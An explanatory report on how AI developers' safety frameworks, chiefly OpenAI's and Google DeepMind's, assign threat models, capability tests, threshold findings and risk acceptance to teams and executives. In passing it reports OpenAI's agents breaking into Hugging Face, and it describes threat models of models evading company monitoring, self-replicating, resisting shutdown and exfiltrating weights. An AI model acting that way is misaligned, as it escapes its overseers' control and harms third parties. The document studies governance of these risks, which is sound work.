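# How risk categories in AI developers' safety frameworks determine which teams own the evaluations

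## What is a risk category in a safety framework, and what does it mean to own its evaluation?

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer lists the severe risks it tests its models for and sets out what it will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The lists are short and cover extreme risks, such as help with building a biological weapon, large-scale cyberattacks and the loss of human control over an AI system. Each area of risk listed is a risk category (Google DeepMind calls it a risk domain). For each category, somebody has to decide what exactly could go wrong, devise tests for it, run them on each new model, read the results and decide whether the model can be released. Developers publish the lists but say much less about who does this work.

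### How developers came to publish frameworks

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. The first policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest entry in METR's index, *Published company policies*. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. Its thesis was that a developer needs scientific evidence, gathered in advance, to know when it can safely proceed. OpenAI (2023) also presented the document as one way of keeping voluntary safety commitments it had made that July.

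Google DeepMind dates its first Frontier Safety Framework to 17 May 2024. That month, sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies. The promises were voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

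In the early frameworks, developers made promises about models that did not exist yet. OpenAI still judged in the second version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, even with no safeguards. It made the promises early because some safeguards, such as hardened security, take a long time to build.

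### What goes on the list

METR found three dangers recurring across the policies: biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The lists otherwise differ. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covered two areas and Google DeepMind's covered five.

What counts as a risk category depends largely on how severe a harm must be to qualify. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI set the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It listed three Tracked Categories, which it measures at every launch the framework covers: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Areas that it studies but that do not meet its criteria for tracking are called Research Categories. A year later, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy Californian and European law. This framework has a much lower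 threshold (more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident) and four categories, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older document the foundation of its approach, so it now has two official lists of the risks it tests for.

In 2023 OpenAI gave three reasons for dividing risks into categories. Bringing out a model's full abilities takes different methods in different fields. Separate categories let the company use "domain-specific talent" to build the tests for each. Safeguards designed for one risk are also less disruptive than general ones. The second reason connects the categories to the division of labour, since it makes a category partly a way of assigning tests to people who know the field. But OpenAI did not write, in 2023 or in 2025, that each category has its own team.

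### One category from end to end

Each category has a threat model, a written account of how a capability could lead to a particular harm. Developers use the threat model to set capability thresholds, which describe the levels of ability at which the developer must act. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and OpenAI has two per category, High and Critical. Capability evaluations test whether a model can do what the threat model describes. Safeguards, which Google DeepMind calls mitigations, reduce the risk from a model that can.

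OpenAI's threat model for cybersecurity starts from the scarcity of skilled attackers, which limits the number of serious attacks. A model that does the skilled work removes that limit. OpenAI also describes a second path to harm, in which a model able to act alone for long periods gets around the company's own monitoring and so undermines its control of every other risk.

A model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. A team building tests can set out to measure exploits in "many" systems, whereas OpenAI's 2023 version put the first route to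 Critical at exploits "across all software projects", which no tester could have fully demonstrated.

The tests come in two forms. Scalable evaluations are automated, with a score fixed in advance that signals a threshold may have been crossed. Deep dives are slower checks on those results, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous work out of the model, or studies by outside evaluators. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The 2025 framework gives only one sample test, from biology. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the document contains almost nothing about the evaluations, so readers have to turn to the system cards, the reports that OpenAI publishes with its models.

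For a model at High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires tight security. It also requires protection against misuse before any outside release, and protection against misalignment (a model pursuing aims or using means that nobody intended) before large-scale internal use. OpenAI had not finished a standard for Critical in the 2025 framework, which required it to halt further development until it had specified one.

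That clause became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI reported that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further evaluations had shown Astra to be its first model at that level. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company says it added training to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, further protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop activity that looks unauthorised. It released the model on 3 September with its *Safety overview* (2026).

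### Four duties that people call ownership

Saying that a team "owns" cybersecurity testing could mean that it has any of four duties. The division below is an analyst's tool for reading the documents and is not taken from any developer.

1. Writing the threat model. The holder decides which harm counts, by what steps it could come about, and where the thresholds lie.
2. Building and running the tests. The holder turns a sentence about "reasonably hardened targets" into actual tasks with scores, gets the model to perform at its best, and reports the results. This is the evaluation owner.
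3. Judging whether the model has reached a threshold. Scores do not settle this alone, because a test can be too easy, too narrow or badly run, and someone has to weigh that.
4. Accepting the remaining risk. Safeguards leave some danger over, and someone decides that the company can live with it. The risk owner, the person answerable for keeping the risk acceptable whoever runs the tests, normally belongs here.

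One person could hold all four duties in a small company, but OpenAI divides them. Under its 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of company leaders, approves the threat models and judges the thresholds, and the chief executive or a delegate accepts the remaining risk. For the second duty, OpenAI wrote only that "our team" develops or adopts the evaluations. It was more specific in 2023, when it assigned its Preparedness team to design and run the tests. OpenAI had set up that team in October 2023, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023).

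Outside organizations can also take on some of the second duty. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from within, in some cases with access to unreleased models. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, but its role doesn't change who makes the launch decision.

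Filling all four roles does not guarantee that the danger gets tested. In a hypothetical case, a developer lists manipulation as a risk category, and a policy researcher writes a threat model in which an AI model wins the trust of millions of users over weeks of daily conversation and changes the result of an election. The evaluation team has only nine days before launch, so it cannot run a six-week trial with volunteers. It instead measures how far a single message shifts people's opinions, and the model does no better than a newspaper column. The review committee finds that the score is below the level agreed in advance and records that the model has not reached the threshold. The chief executive reads the record and accepts the remaining risk. Nobody was negligent, but the test did not measure the effect of weeks of conversation, on which the whole threat depended, because nobody was responsible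 for checking that the test still matched the threat model.

The case is invented, but the weakness it illustrates is real. OpenAI describes its scalable evaluations as measuring proxies for the capability in question. For harmful manipulation, it has openly chosen to rely on something other than tests before launch. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for its other three categories. For manipulation, it calls its approach exploratory, sets out no capability levels, and argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than evaluations before it. The argument has some force, since an influence campaign uses many accounts to work on a real audience, and a laboratory has neither. But whoever accepts the remaining risk at launch has little measurement to go on. The framework has a chapter on the allocation of responsibility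 and mentions posts as specific as Head of Preparedness, but it does not assign the testing of any category to anyone.

### What the public evidence can establish

Framework texts are the best evidence of who decides. They are official and dated, and in California a developer has a legal duty to comply with the framework it publishes under Senate Bill 53. (OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* for that purpose, so its more detailed Preparedness Framework presumably carries less legal weight.) They are poor evidence of who tests, as the phrase "our team" illustrates, and they record what a company intended, which may differ from what it did. They also go out of date quickly, so a claim about ownership needs to specify the framework's version and date. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, and Google DeepMind went through four versions of its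 own in 23 months. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising its framework again, after the company's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Job advertisements can supply what the frameworks leave out, because an employer may name a single risk category when advertising for a tester. An advertisement proves that the company wanted someone to do that work when it was posted, but not that anyone was hired or that the job still existed after the next reorganisation. Credits in model reports are more direct evidence of who did the work. A name beside a set of tests is good evidence that the person worked on them for that model. But a list of contributors without their tasks establishes little, and a credit for one model does not make anyone responsible for the next.

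Company statements are reliable evidence of what a company claims and when, but they come from an interested party, and small differences in wording can change their meaning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas the 2025 framework has the SAG review a report on every covered model before deployment. The 2026 sentence alone doesn't show whether the rule is now looser or the drafting is imprecise about a process that now also covers research models.

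Press reports are often the only source for departures, reassignments and internal disputes, which companies have little reason to announce, but they are a bad source for what a framework contains. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) accurately described and quoted OpenAI's warning about Astra, but it also listed harmful persuasion among the framework's categories, almost sixteen months after OpenAI had removed it. A reader who relied on that article would look for the owner of a test that the framework no longer required.

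## Who does what between naming a category and deciding on a launch?

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, is OpenAI's fullest account of how it gets from a risk category to a launch. It still appears to be in force, as OpenAI does not seem to have published a third version by mid-November 2026. When OpenAI designated Astra Critical in September 2026, it linked to version 2 as the standard it had applied. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was already rewriting that standard, as its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that dates largely from 2023.

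### Choosing what to track

OpenAI starts with a broad risk assessment that draws on its own research and on advice from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. If a capability creates a real risk of severe harm, the company may make it a Tracked Category. OpenAI set five criteria for this, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
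2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of, for example, 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

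"Plausible" and "severe" overlap almost completely, since both require a believable route to a severe harm. The other three criteria mostly determine which risks qualify. "Net new" excludes anything a determined person could already have done with a search engine and a library. The fifth criterion excludes harms that build up slowly enough for society to notice and correct them.

The "measurable" criterion matters most for who owns the tests, because a danger that nobody knows how to test cannot become a Tracked Category, however grave it is. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes Tracked Categories as established areas in which the company has "mature evaluations". The tests therefore have to exist, or at least be within reach, before a danger can go on the main list. This is somewhat circular, because an area without testers is unlikely to develop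 mature tests. OpenAI's remedy is the Research Category, for which it promises to develop threat models and invest in measurement.

OpenAI's leadership controls the list of risk categories. The Safety Advisory Group reviews any proposed change to the framework and makes a recommendation before leadership decides. The company promises to review the framework at least once a year, though a review need not lead to a change.

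### From threat model to Capabilities Report

For each Tracked Category, OpenAI writes a threat model and derives the High and Critical thresholds from it. OpenAI does not say who writes the threat models, only that they draw on information gathered "across OpenAI teams" and from external experts. It names the SAG as the approver.

OpenAI then has to decide whether the procedure covers a particular model. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any agent that only employees will use if that agent substantially advances what AI agents can do. An existing model can be reassessed if OpenAI changes the conditions of its release, for instance by letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). The SAG decides unclear cases.

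Every covered model goes through the automated, scalable evaluations. For the framework's biology sample, domain experts wrote questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release, including how to solve laboratory problems. OpenAI does not specify whether these experts were employees. Other tests check whether the model can work directly with tools, for example to order materials online.

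The results go into a Capabilities Report, together with any observations that affect how to read them. The SAG can then find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend the corresponding safeguards. If the scores stayed below the preset levels, it can find that the model has not crossed the threshold and recommend no further action. It can instead ask for a deep dive, such as a laboratory study.

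These rules give the people who build the tests considerable influence. Suppose the preset level for a biology test is 70% and a model scores 66%. The SAG may stop there, although the outcome depends on how hard the questions were and on who chose 70%. OpenAI wrote only that "we" set these levels. The SAG can examine how reliable the tests are and order a deep dive even after a low score, but it needs some reason to doubt the score.

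OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. A low score can therefore end scrutiny of the model, while a high score leads to more. A test that is too hard, or that misses the dangerous part of a task, does the most damage in this system because it produces the low score that ends scrutiny.

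### From Safeguards Report to launch

If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI can start work on safeguards before the SAG makes a formal finding. It considers the danger of a malicious user exploiting the model separately from the danger of a misaligned model causing harm by itself. For each plausible route to harm, staff pick a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works and the level of performance it must reach. For malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the model reliably refuses their requests, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable damage, or that only trustworthy people have access.

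A Safeguards Report then sets out the possible routes to harm, the evidence that the safeguards work, the limits of that evidence and the remaining risk. The SAG weighs the report against the model's capabilities and the threat model. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more restricted release. OpenAI wants any further demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

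The SAG also considers what other companies have released. OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

### The Safety Advisory Group and the people above it

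The SAG advises, and "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or their designee, makes the final decision. Leadership also provides the resources for the work, so the same person can determine how much testing the company has the resources to do and whether the results are good enough.

Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them for continuity. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI expects the post to rotate. Leadership can also make decisions without the SAG's participation. OpenAI included this rule so that the group could not "filibuster".

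That rule has a practical purpose, because an advisory group that never finished its review could otherwise hold up an urgent safety measure as well as a product. But OpenAI has a separate fast track for risks that develop quickly, and it did not limit the rule to emergencies. Read literally, the rule allows a launch without any recommendation from the SAG.

Leadership is restrained mostly by the fact that others can see its decisions. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations unless the material is highly sensitive. They can also report suspected violations. Staff would therefore probably know if an executive overrode the SAG. The public can expect to see the capability results and the company's reasons for major deployments, though OpenAI reserves the right to redact them. It does not promise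 to publish the SAG's recommendation.

The board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions and demand reports. Version 2 does not require the committee to approve a launch beforehand, so a reversal could come after the product is in use.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 may have given the committee a much stronger power than review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to halt a model's release. There is reason for caution, because the group hedges the claim and is a critic that wants the committee to act.

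### What has changed since April 2025

The Frontier Governance Framework did not change the chain of decision. OpenAI refers readers to version 2's appendix on the SAG's role for details of how it decides on deployments. The Frontier Governance Framework's two upper cybersecurity tiers repeat most of the wording of High and Critical, so the same tests can presumably serve both documents.

Under the new document, OpenAI must now record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. The document also makes OpenAI OpCo LLC legally responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance in the European Union, where the Irish company's directors also oversee the risk. A regulator needs these assignments to establish who is liable, but they don't identify who tests for cyberattacks.

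The larger change concerns the period before a launch and came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI now requires a monitoring system for advanced models that can use external tools, and the system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The company aspires to turn this documentation into a full safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable, but it is still working on a framework for doing so.

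By November, OpenAI was dividing its precautions into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Version 2 already required safeguards during development for a model at Critical, and allowed tests on an unfinished model if OpenAI's forecasts justified them. The newer practice makes checks before release routine, so someone has to prepare evidence and someone else has to judge it more often, possibly while the model is still changing.

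### ChatGPT agent and the use of doubt

In July 2025, three months after publishing version 2 of its safety framework, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. ChatGPT agent can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. This made the tool-use part of the biology tests directly relevant, since a system that can order materials presents a different problem from one that only answers questions.

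A model reaches High in this category if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That help is measured against what a novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI can designate a model High without proof that it has this ability. The company later explained that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule the possibility out, even without direct evidence. Help Net Security traces the approach to 2025, when OpenAI's models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

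Version 2 assigned the finding on ChatGPT agent to the SAG and the launch decision to the chief executive or a delegate. It assigned the tests to "our team", with outside evaluators if the SAG wanted a deeper check, but it does not establish which individuals tested this model. The consequences of a High finding are much clearer. Before release, OpenAI had to have the same tight security and protection against misuse that it requires at High in cybersecurity.

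The findings that OpenAI listed for the SAG in version 2 do not include "We cannot rule it out", although the list was open-ended. With such a finding, testers no longer need to show that a model is dangerous, because failing to show that it is safe can be enough. This is a sensible rule when a missed danger could kill thousands of people and a false alarm leads to some extra safeguards. However, OpenAI did not specify in the framework how much doubt is enough, so the result depends on the judgement of whoever reads the evidence.

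A year later, OpenAI handled doubt about Astra differently. When it could not rule out the Critical level, it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test it before release. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI did not classify Astra as Critical until after further evaluations.

Doubt was enough to designate a model High, but at Critical it was enough only for precautions while testing continued. The difference may be because a Critical finding would have triggered the halt to further development under version 2. Whatever the reason, the additional tests on Astra, and the choice of who ran them, mattered more than they would have under the 2025 approach.

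### Google DeepMind's procedure

Google DeepMind's procedure has much the same stages but fewer named participants. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) starts from four risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined domain for AI research and misalignment. For each domain, the company develops harm scenarios and defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause them. Some domains, including misalignment, also have a Tracked Capability Level for harm that would be significant but not severe.

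The company assesses a new frontier model against these levels before its first external release. It relies mainly on early warning evaluations, which test for the specific scenarios and estimate how close the model is to a level. When a later version finishes a round of training, the company checks whether that version is so much more capable that the earlier assessment no longer holds, and if so, repeats the full assessment. The company may skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable.

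Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical Capability Level, because a model just under the level today could have a successor over it before the next full assessment. OpenAI's preset scores, by comparison, indicate that a model may already have reached the relevant level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyzes it more closely and prepares a response plan, which usually means new safeguards. But if Google concludes that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may respond by moving the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was badly placed, but a company in a hurry might also want to move it, and Google does not specify who has to approve the change.

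If a model does reach a level, the company develops safeguards and assesses the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with them in place. It may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models and what competitors already offer. At a Critical Capability Level, it must add a safety case. The company can release the model externally only after the appropriate governance function finds the residual risk acceptable. For AI research and misalignment, the same rule also covers high-risk uses inside Google, such as having the model build internal security systems.

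Google is more permissive than OpenAI in how it accounts for competitors' models. It may count the additional risk from releasing its own model as low if other public models are similarly capable and poorly protected. It has not adopted OpenAI's conditions, which are a public acknowledgement and stronger safeguards than the competitor's.

In its one-paragraph section on governance, Google asserts that responsibilities for assessing and reducing risk are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation, but does not name a committee, an executive or a team. The change log lists this description among the additions in version 3.1.

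### Who holds each duty

The table sets both procedures against the four duties that people may mean by ownership.

| Duty | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the threat model | "We", with outside experts; the SAG approves it | "We"; no approving body named |
| Building and running the tests | "Our team"; outside evaluators for some deep dives | "We", with internal and external experts as needed |
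| Judging whether the model has reached a threshold | The SAG, whose chair makes any final decision the group needs | "We"; no body named |
| Accepting the remaining risk | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the SAG; the board may reverse the decision | "The appropriate governance function" |

Both companies specify who makes decisions more precisely than who runs the evaluations. The difference is large at OpenAI, which describes how a decision moves from the SAG to the chief executive and on to the board but attributes the evaluations only to "our team". It is small at Google DeepMind because the company describes even its final decision-maker by function.

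The vagueness about testing matters more at Google DeepMind than the table shows, because Google requires the governance function's review only for models that have reached one of the levels. If the assessment finds that a model has reached none, Google deems it acceptable for release, so the people who run and interpret the early warning evaluations have in effect made the safety decision under this framework. OpenAI, by contrast, sends the Capabilities Report to the SAG whatever the scores are.

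In 2023, OpenAI made its Preparedness team responsible for research, monitoring and forecasting as well as the tests. It also had the team collect recommendations from others, including Security, Policy Research and Superalignment, a group that worked on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) still described a preparedness team that identified, forecast and quantified dangerous capabilities, but assigned the monitoring of products in use to separate platform safety teams. Version 2, published about ten weeks later, refers to "our team" instead of a preparedness team.

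The outside assessors OpenAI announced in November 2026 do not fill this gap. They will have unusually deep access, in some cases including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But the assignments ITPro describes concern alignment, monitoring and the training process. None of the four organisations is assigned to test whether a model has reached High or Critical in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI promises independent evaluation for those tests only if it judges that a deployment warrants one, and when such an evaluation is available and feasible.

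A company can reasonably leave team names out of a policy, since teams change more often than policies do. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026), a blog post, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team in August 2026 and moved its work into other groups. If the report is right, the 2023 framework would have needed a correction that month, because it assigned the evaluations to a team that no longer existed. Version 2 needed no correction, since "our team" can refer to whichever group does the work now.

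## What did OpenAI change in its categories in 2025, and where did the work go?

In a 2023 statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI announced its Preparedness team and named four dangers that it intended to track. These were cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and autonomous replication and adaptation, which is a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. In the framework of December 2023, OpenAI widened the last of these to "model autonomy", which also covered AI research done by a model. In version 2, released in April 2025, OpenAI kept cybersecurity as a single category, split CBRN threats and model autonomy into parts with different testing duties, and dropped persuasion from the framework.

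### Four categories with one owner

In 2023, OpenAI described its categories as the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. A tripwire doesn't have to be a catastrophe in itself, which helps explain why persuasion was on the list. OpenAI thought a sufficiently persuasive model could be used to extract secrets or control nation-states.

Each category had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. In the model autonomy category, a model rated medium could rent a server or complete a small freelance job. A model rated high could carry out open-ended machine-learning tasks in the code a company uses to build its models. A model was rated critical if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with little human instruction, smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or do AI research entirely by itself.

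In 2023, the same rules applied to all four categories. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if its risk was high or below. The Preparedness team designed and ran the tests in every category, including persuasion and cyberattacks. OpenAI wanted testing before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

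### Where each category went

The table follows each 2023 category into version 2. The "before" duty was the same in every row: continual testing by the Preparedness team.

| 2023 category | Place in version 2 | Duty to test, before and after | Likely owner since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked Category | Continual testing before; tests at every covered launch after | "Our team"; by August 2026, probably under a research leader for cybersecurity |
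| CBRN: biological and chemical | Tracked Category | Continual testing before; tests at every covered launch after, with biology first | "Our team"; by August 2026, probably under a research leader for biology and chemistry |
| CBRN: nuclear and radiological | Research Category | Continual testing before; no capability test required at launch after | Not named; OpenAI planned to consult US national security bodies |
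| Persuasion | Outside the framework | Continual testing before; no duty under the framework after | Not named; probably the staff who handle model behaviour, usage policies and misuse |
| Model autonomy: AI self-improvement | Tracked Category | Continual testing before; tests at every covered launch after | "Our team"; by August 2026, probably under a research leader for AI self-improvement |
| Model autonomy: long-range autonomy | Research Category | Continual testing before; no routine launch test required after | Not named |
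| Model autonomy: autonomous replication and adaptation | Research Category | Continual testing before; no routine launch test required after | Not named |

The last column is mostly inference. The information about research leaders comes from a statement OpenAI gave to a news site in August 2026, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said it had "strong research leaders" in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

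Those three fields match the three Tracked Categories. This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's list and its division of labour now match, but OpenAI made the statement sixteen months after publishing version 2, so it doesn't establish who did the work in 2025. A research leader for cybersecurity also may not be the person who builds or runs the tests, and a short reply to a journalist could easily have left out whoever is responsible for nuclear risk or autonomy.

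The criteria that testers apply also changed in the categories that stayed on the main list. In 2023, one of the two ways a model could reach High in CBRN was by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat. OpenAI regarded even a weak new threat as an early sign of catastrophic ones. Under version 2, a model reaches High only by helping novices with known threats. Helping an expert with a new threat now counts only at Critical, and only if the threat is highly dangerous.

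OpenAI also prioritized biology over chemistry, because biological weapons could do more damage. It uses its biological test results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. The category still covers chemical weapons, but OpenAI can apparently launch a model without separate chemical tests.

### Why model autonomy became three categories

OpenAI gave two reasons for separating AI self-improvement from the rest of model autonomy. The first was that self-improvement poses a distinct risk. If models speed up AI research, new abilities could appear faster than the company can track them, and the damage might be impossible to undo. The second was that the tests for self-improvement are different.

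The sample tests in the 2023 framework support the second reason. For model autonomy, OpenAI imagined testing whether a model could buy server space, find and finish freelance jobs, break through the defences around its own weights, and make the training of models more efficient. A model could be very good at improving training but bad at finding freelance work. A single level for "autonomy" would have hidden that difference, and the engineers who know how to test AI research are not necessarily the right people to test whether a model can support itself.

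The other two parts became Research Categories. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to cause one of the harms described at the High threshold. Autonomous replication and adaptation is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources in a way that causes severe harm without relying on the abilities in a Tracked Category. OpenAI said the threat models for both were not yet mature enough for tracking.

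This argument is less convincing than the one about tests, because OpenAI had already written thresholds and sample tests for replication in 2023. It did warn that the thresholds were speculative, so it may have learned since then that they were of little use. But the change weakened the consequences of a bad result. Under the 2023 rules, a model that could survive and replicate in the outside world was rated Critical, and OpenAI could not continue developing it without enough safeguards to bring the risk down. In version 2, the listed response is to make replication a Tracked Category. Other rules might still restrict such a model, for instance if it was also High in cybersecurity, but replication no longer has its own threshold.

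OpenAI set new thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it either is a superhuman research scientist or produces an improvement as large as the step from the o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time this would have taken in 2024, with the faster pace lasting several months.

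Testers could check the 2023 version of High by giving a model a task. The new version depends on how much the model helps OpenAI's own staff, so testers presumably need evidence from the research teams, whose own success creates the risk. OpenAI calls the measure of research speed at Critical a lagging indicator. By the time anyone could confirm it, research would already have been running at several times its old pace for months. The superhuman research scientist criterion is meant to provide an earlier warning.

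### Why nuclear and radiological risks went to research

OpenAI argued for moving nuclear weapons off the main list because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. Basic facts about their design are public, but the expertise needed to make one work is classified. Building one also requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which are hard to get.

In one of OpenAI's 2023 sample tests, specialists would write instructions for making a weapon, some using only a search engine and others using a search engine and GPT, and graders would compare the results for accuracy and completeness. OpenAI intended to do this for nuclear and radiological threats as well as biological ones. But only graders with access to secret information could tell whether instructions for a nuclear weapon would work, and they could not freely share the answer with a company.

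The argument is weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and don't require fissile material or a secret design. OpenAI wrote only that its nuclear work also informs its work on radiological weapons, and that it would prioritize nuclear research because the harm is likely to be much greater. That priority is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why radiological risk could not be tested.

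OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons, and it checks how well they do so. These checks are closer to a test of safeguards than to a capability evaluation, since a model that refuses every question may still know the answers. The team that runs them may be different from the one that evaluates capabilities, but OpenAI doesn't specify.

### Fewer levels, fewer drills and a different timetable

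Version 2 also changed how much work each category requires. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels, saying that they had played no operational part in its preparedness work. That explanation is slightly odd, since medium had been the ceiling for release under the 2023 rules. With those levels gone, testers no longer have to decide whether a weak model is low or medium, and can concentrate on whether it has reached High.

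The framework now gives less warning of rising risks. In 2023, OpenAI wanted several levels so that it could get ahead of growing threats, and it planned a scorecard showing each model's level before and after safeguards. Readers could have seen that a risk was increasing when its level moved from low to medium. With only two thresholds, a model just below High can receive the same finding as one far below it.

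OpenAI also stopped measuring safeguards by running the same capability tests on a model with and without them, as the first framework had called for. Version 2 describes this approach as flawed but gives little explanation. The likely problem is that a model trained to refuse will score badly on a test of weapon-making even if a determined attacker could get around its refusals. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately, for example by paying outsiders to find ways past it or by checking how quickly its staff detect misuse. Part of the work therefore moved from people who measure capabilities to people who try to break safeguards and monitor for misuse.

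Safety drills became a lower priority. In 2023, OpenAI had the SAG call for a drill at least once a year, with the Preparedness team managing it. The drills were meant to rehearse the response to fast-moving emergencies and build "muscle memory", and they could test whether that response would hold up under pressure from the company's business or culture. In 2025, OpenAI replaced this emphasis with continuous attempts to break its own safeguards. This is better for finding technical weaknesses, but it gives executives no practice in stopping a profitable project at short notice. OpenAI had to do roughly that in August 2026, though it is impossible to know whether a drill would have helped.

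Several smaller duties disappeared or became optional:

- The Preparedness team no longer had to send a monthly report to the SAG, the company's leadership and the board. Version 2 has reports for individual launches instead.
- The first framework promised independent audits of the test results. Under version 2, OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it judges that a launch warrants it.
- The Preparedness team had been responsible for looking out for "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers that nobody had yet put on the list. Version 2 relies on a general risk assessment, with no team named for it.

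OpenAI said it changed the timetable because it was releasing models more often. Advances in reasoning had let it improve models with less new training, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. The total amount of testing may therefore have grown even as the number of categories and required reports fell. Neither framework includes staff or budget figures that would show whether it did.

### What happened to persuasion

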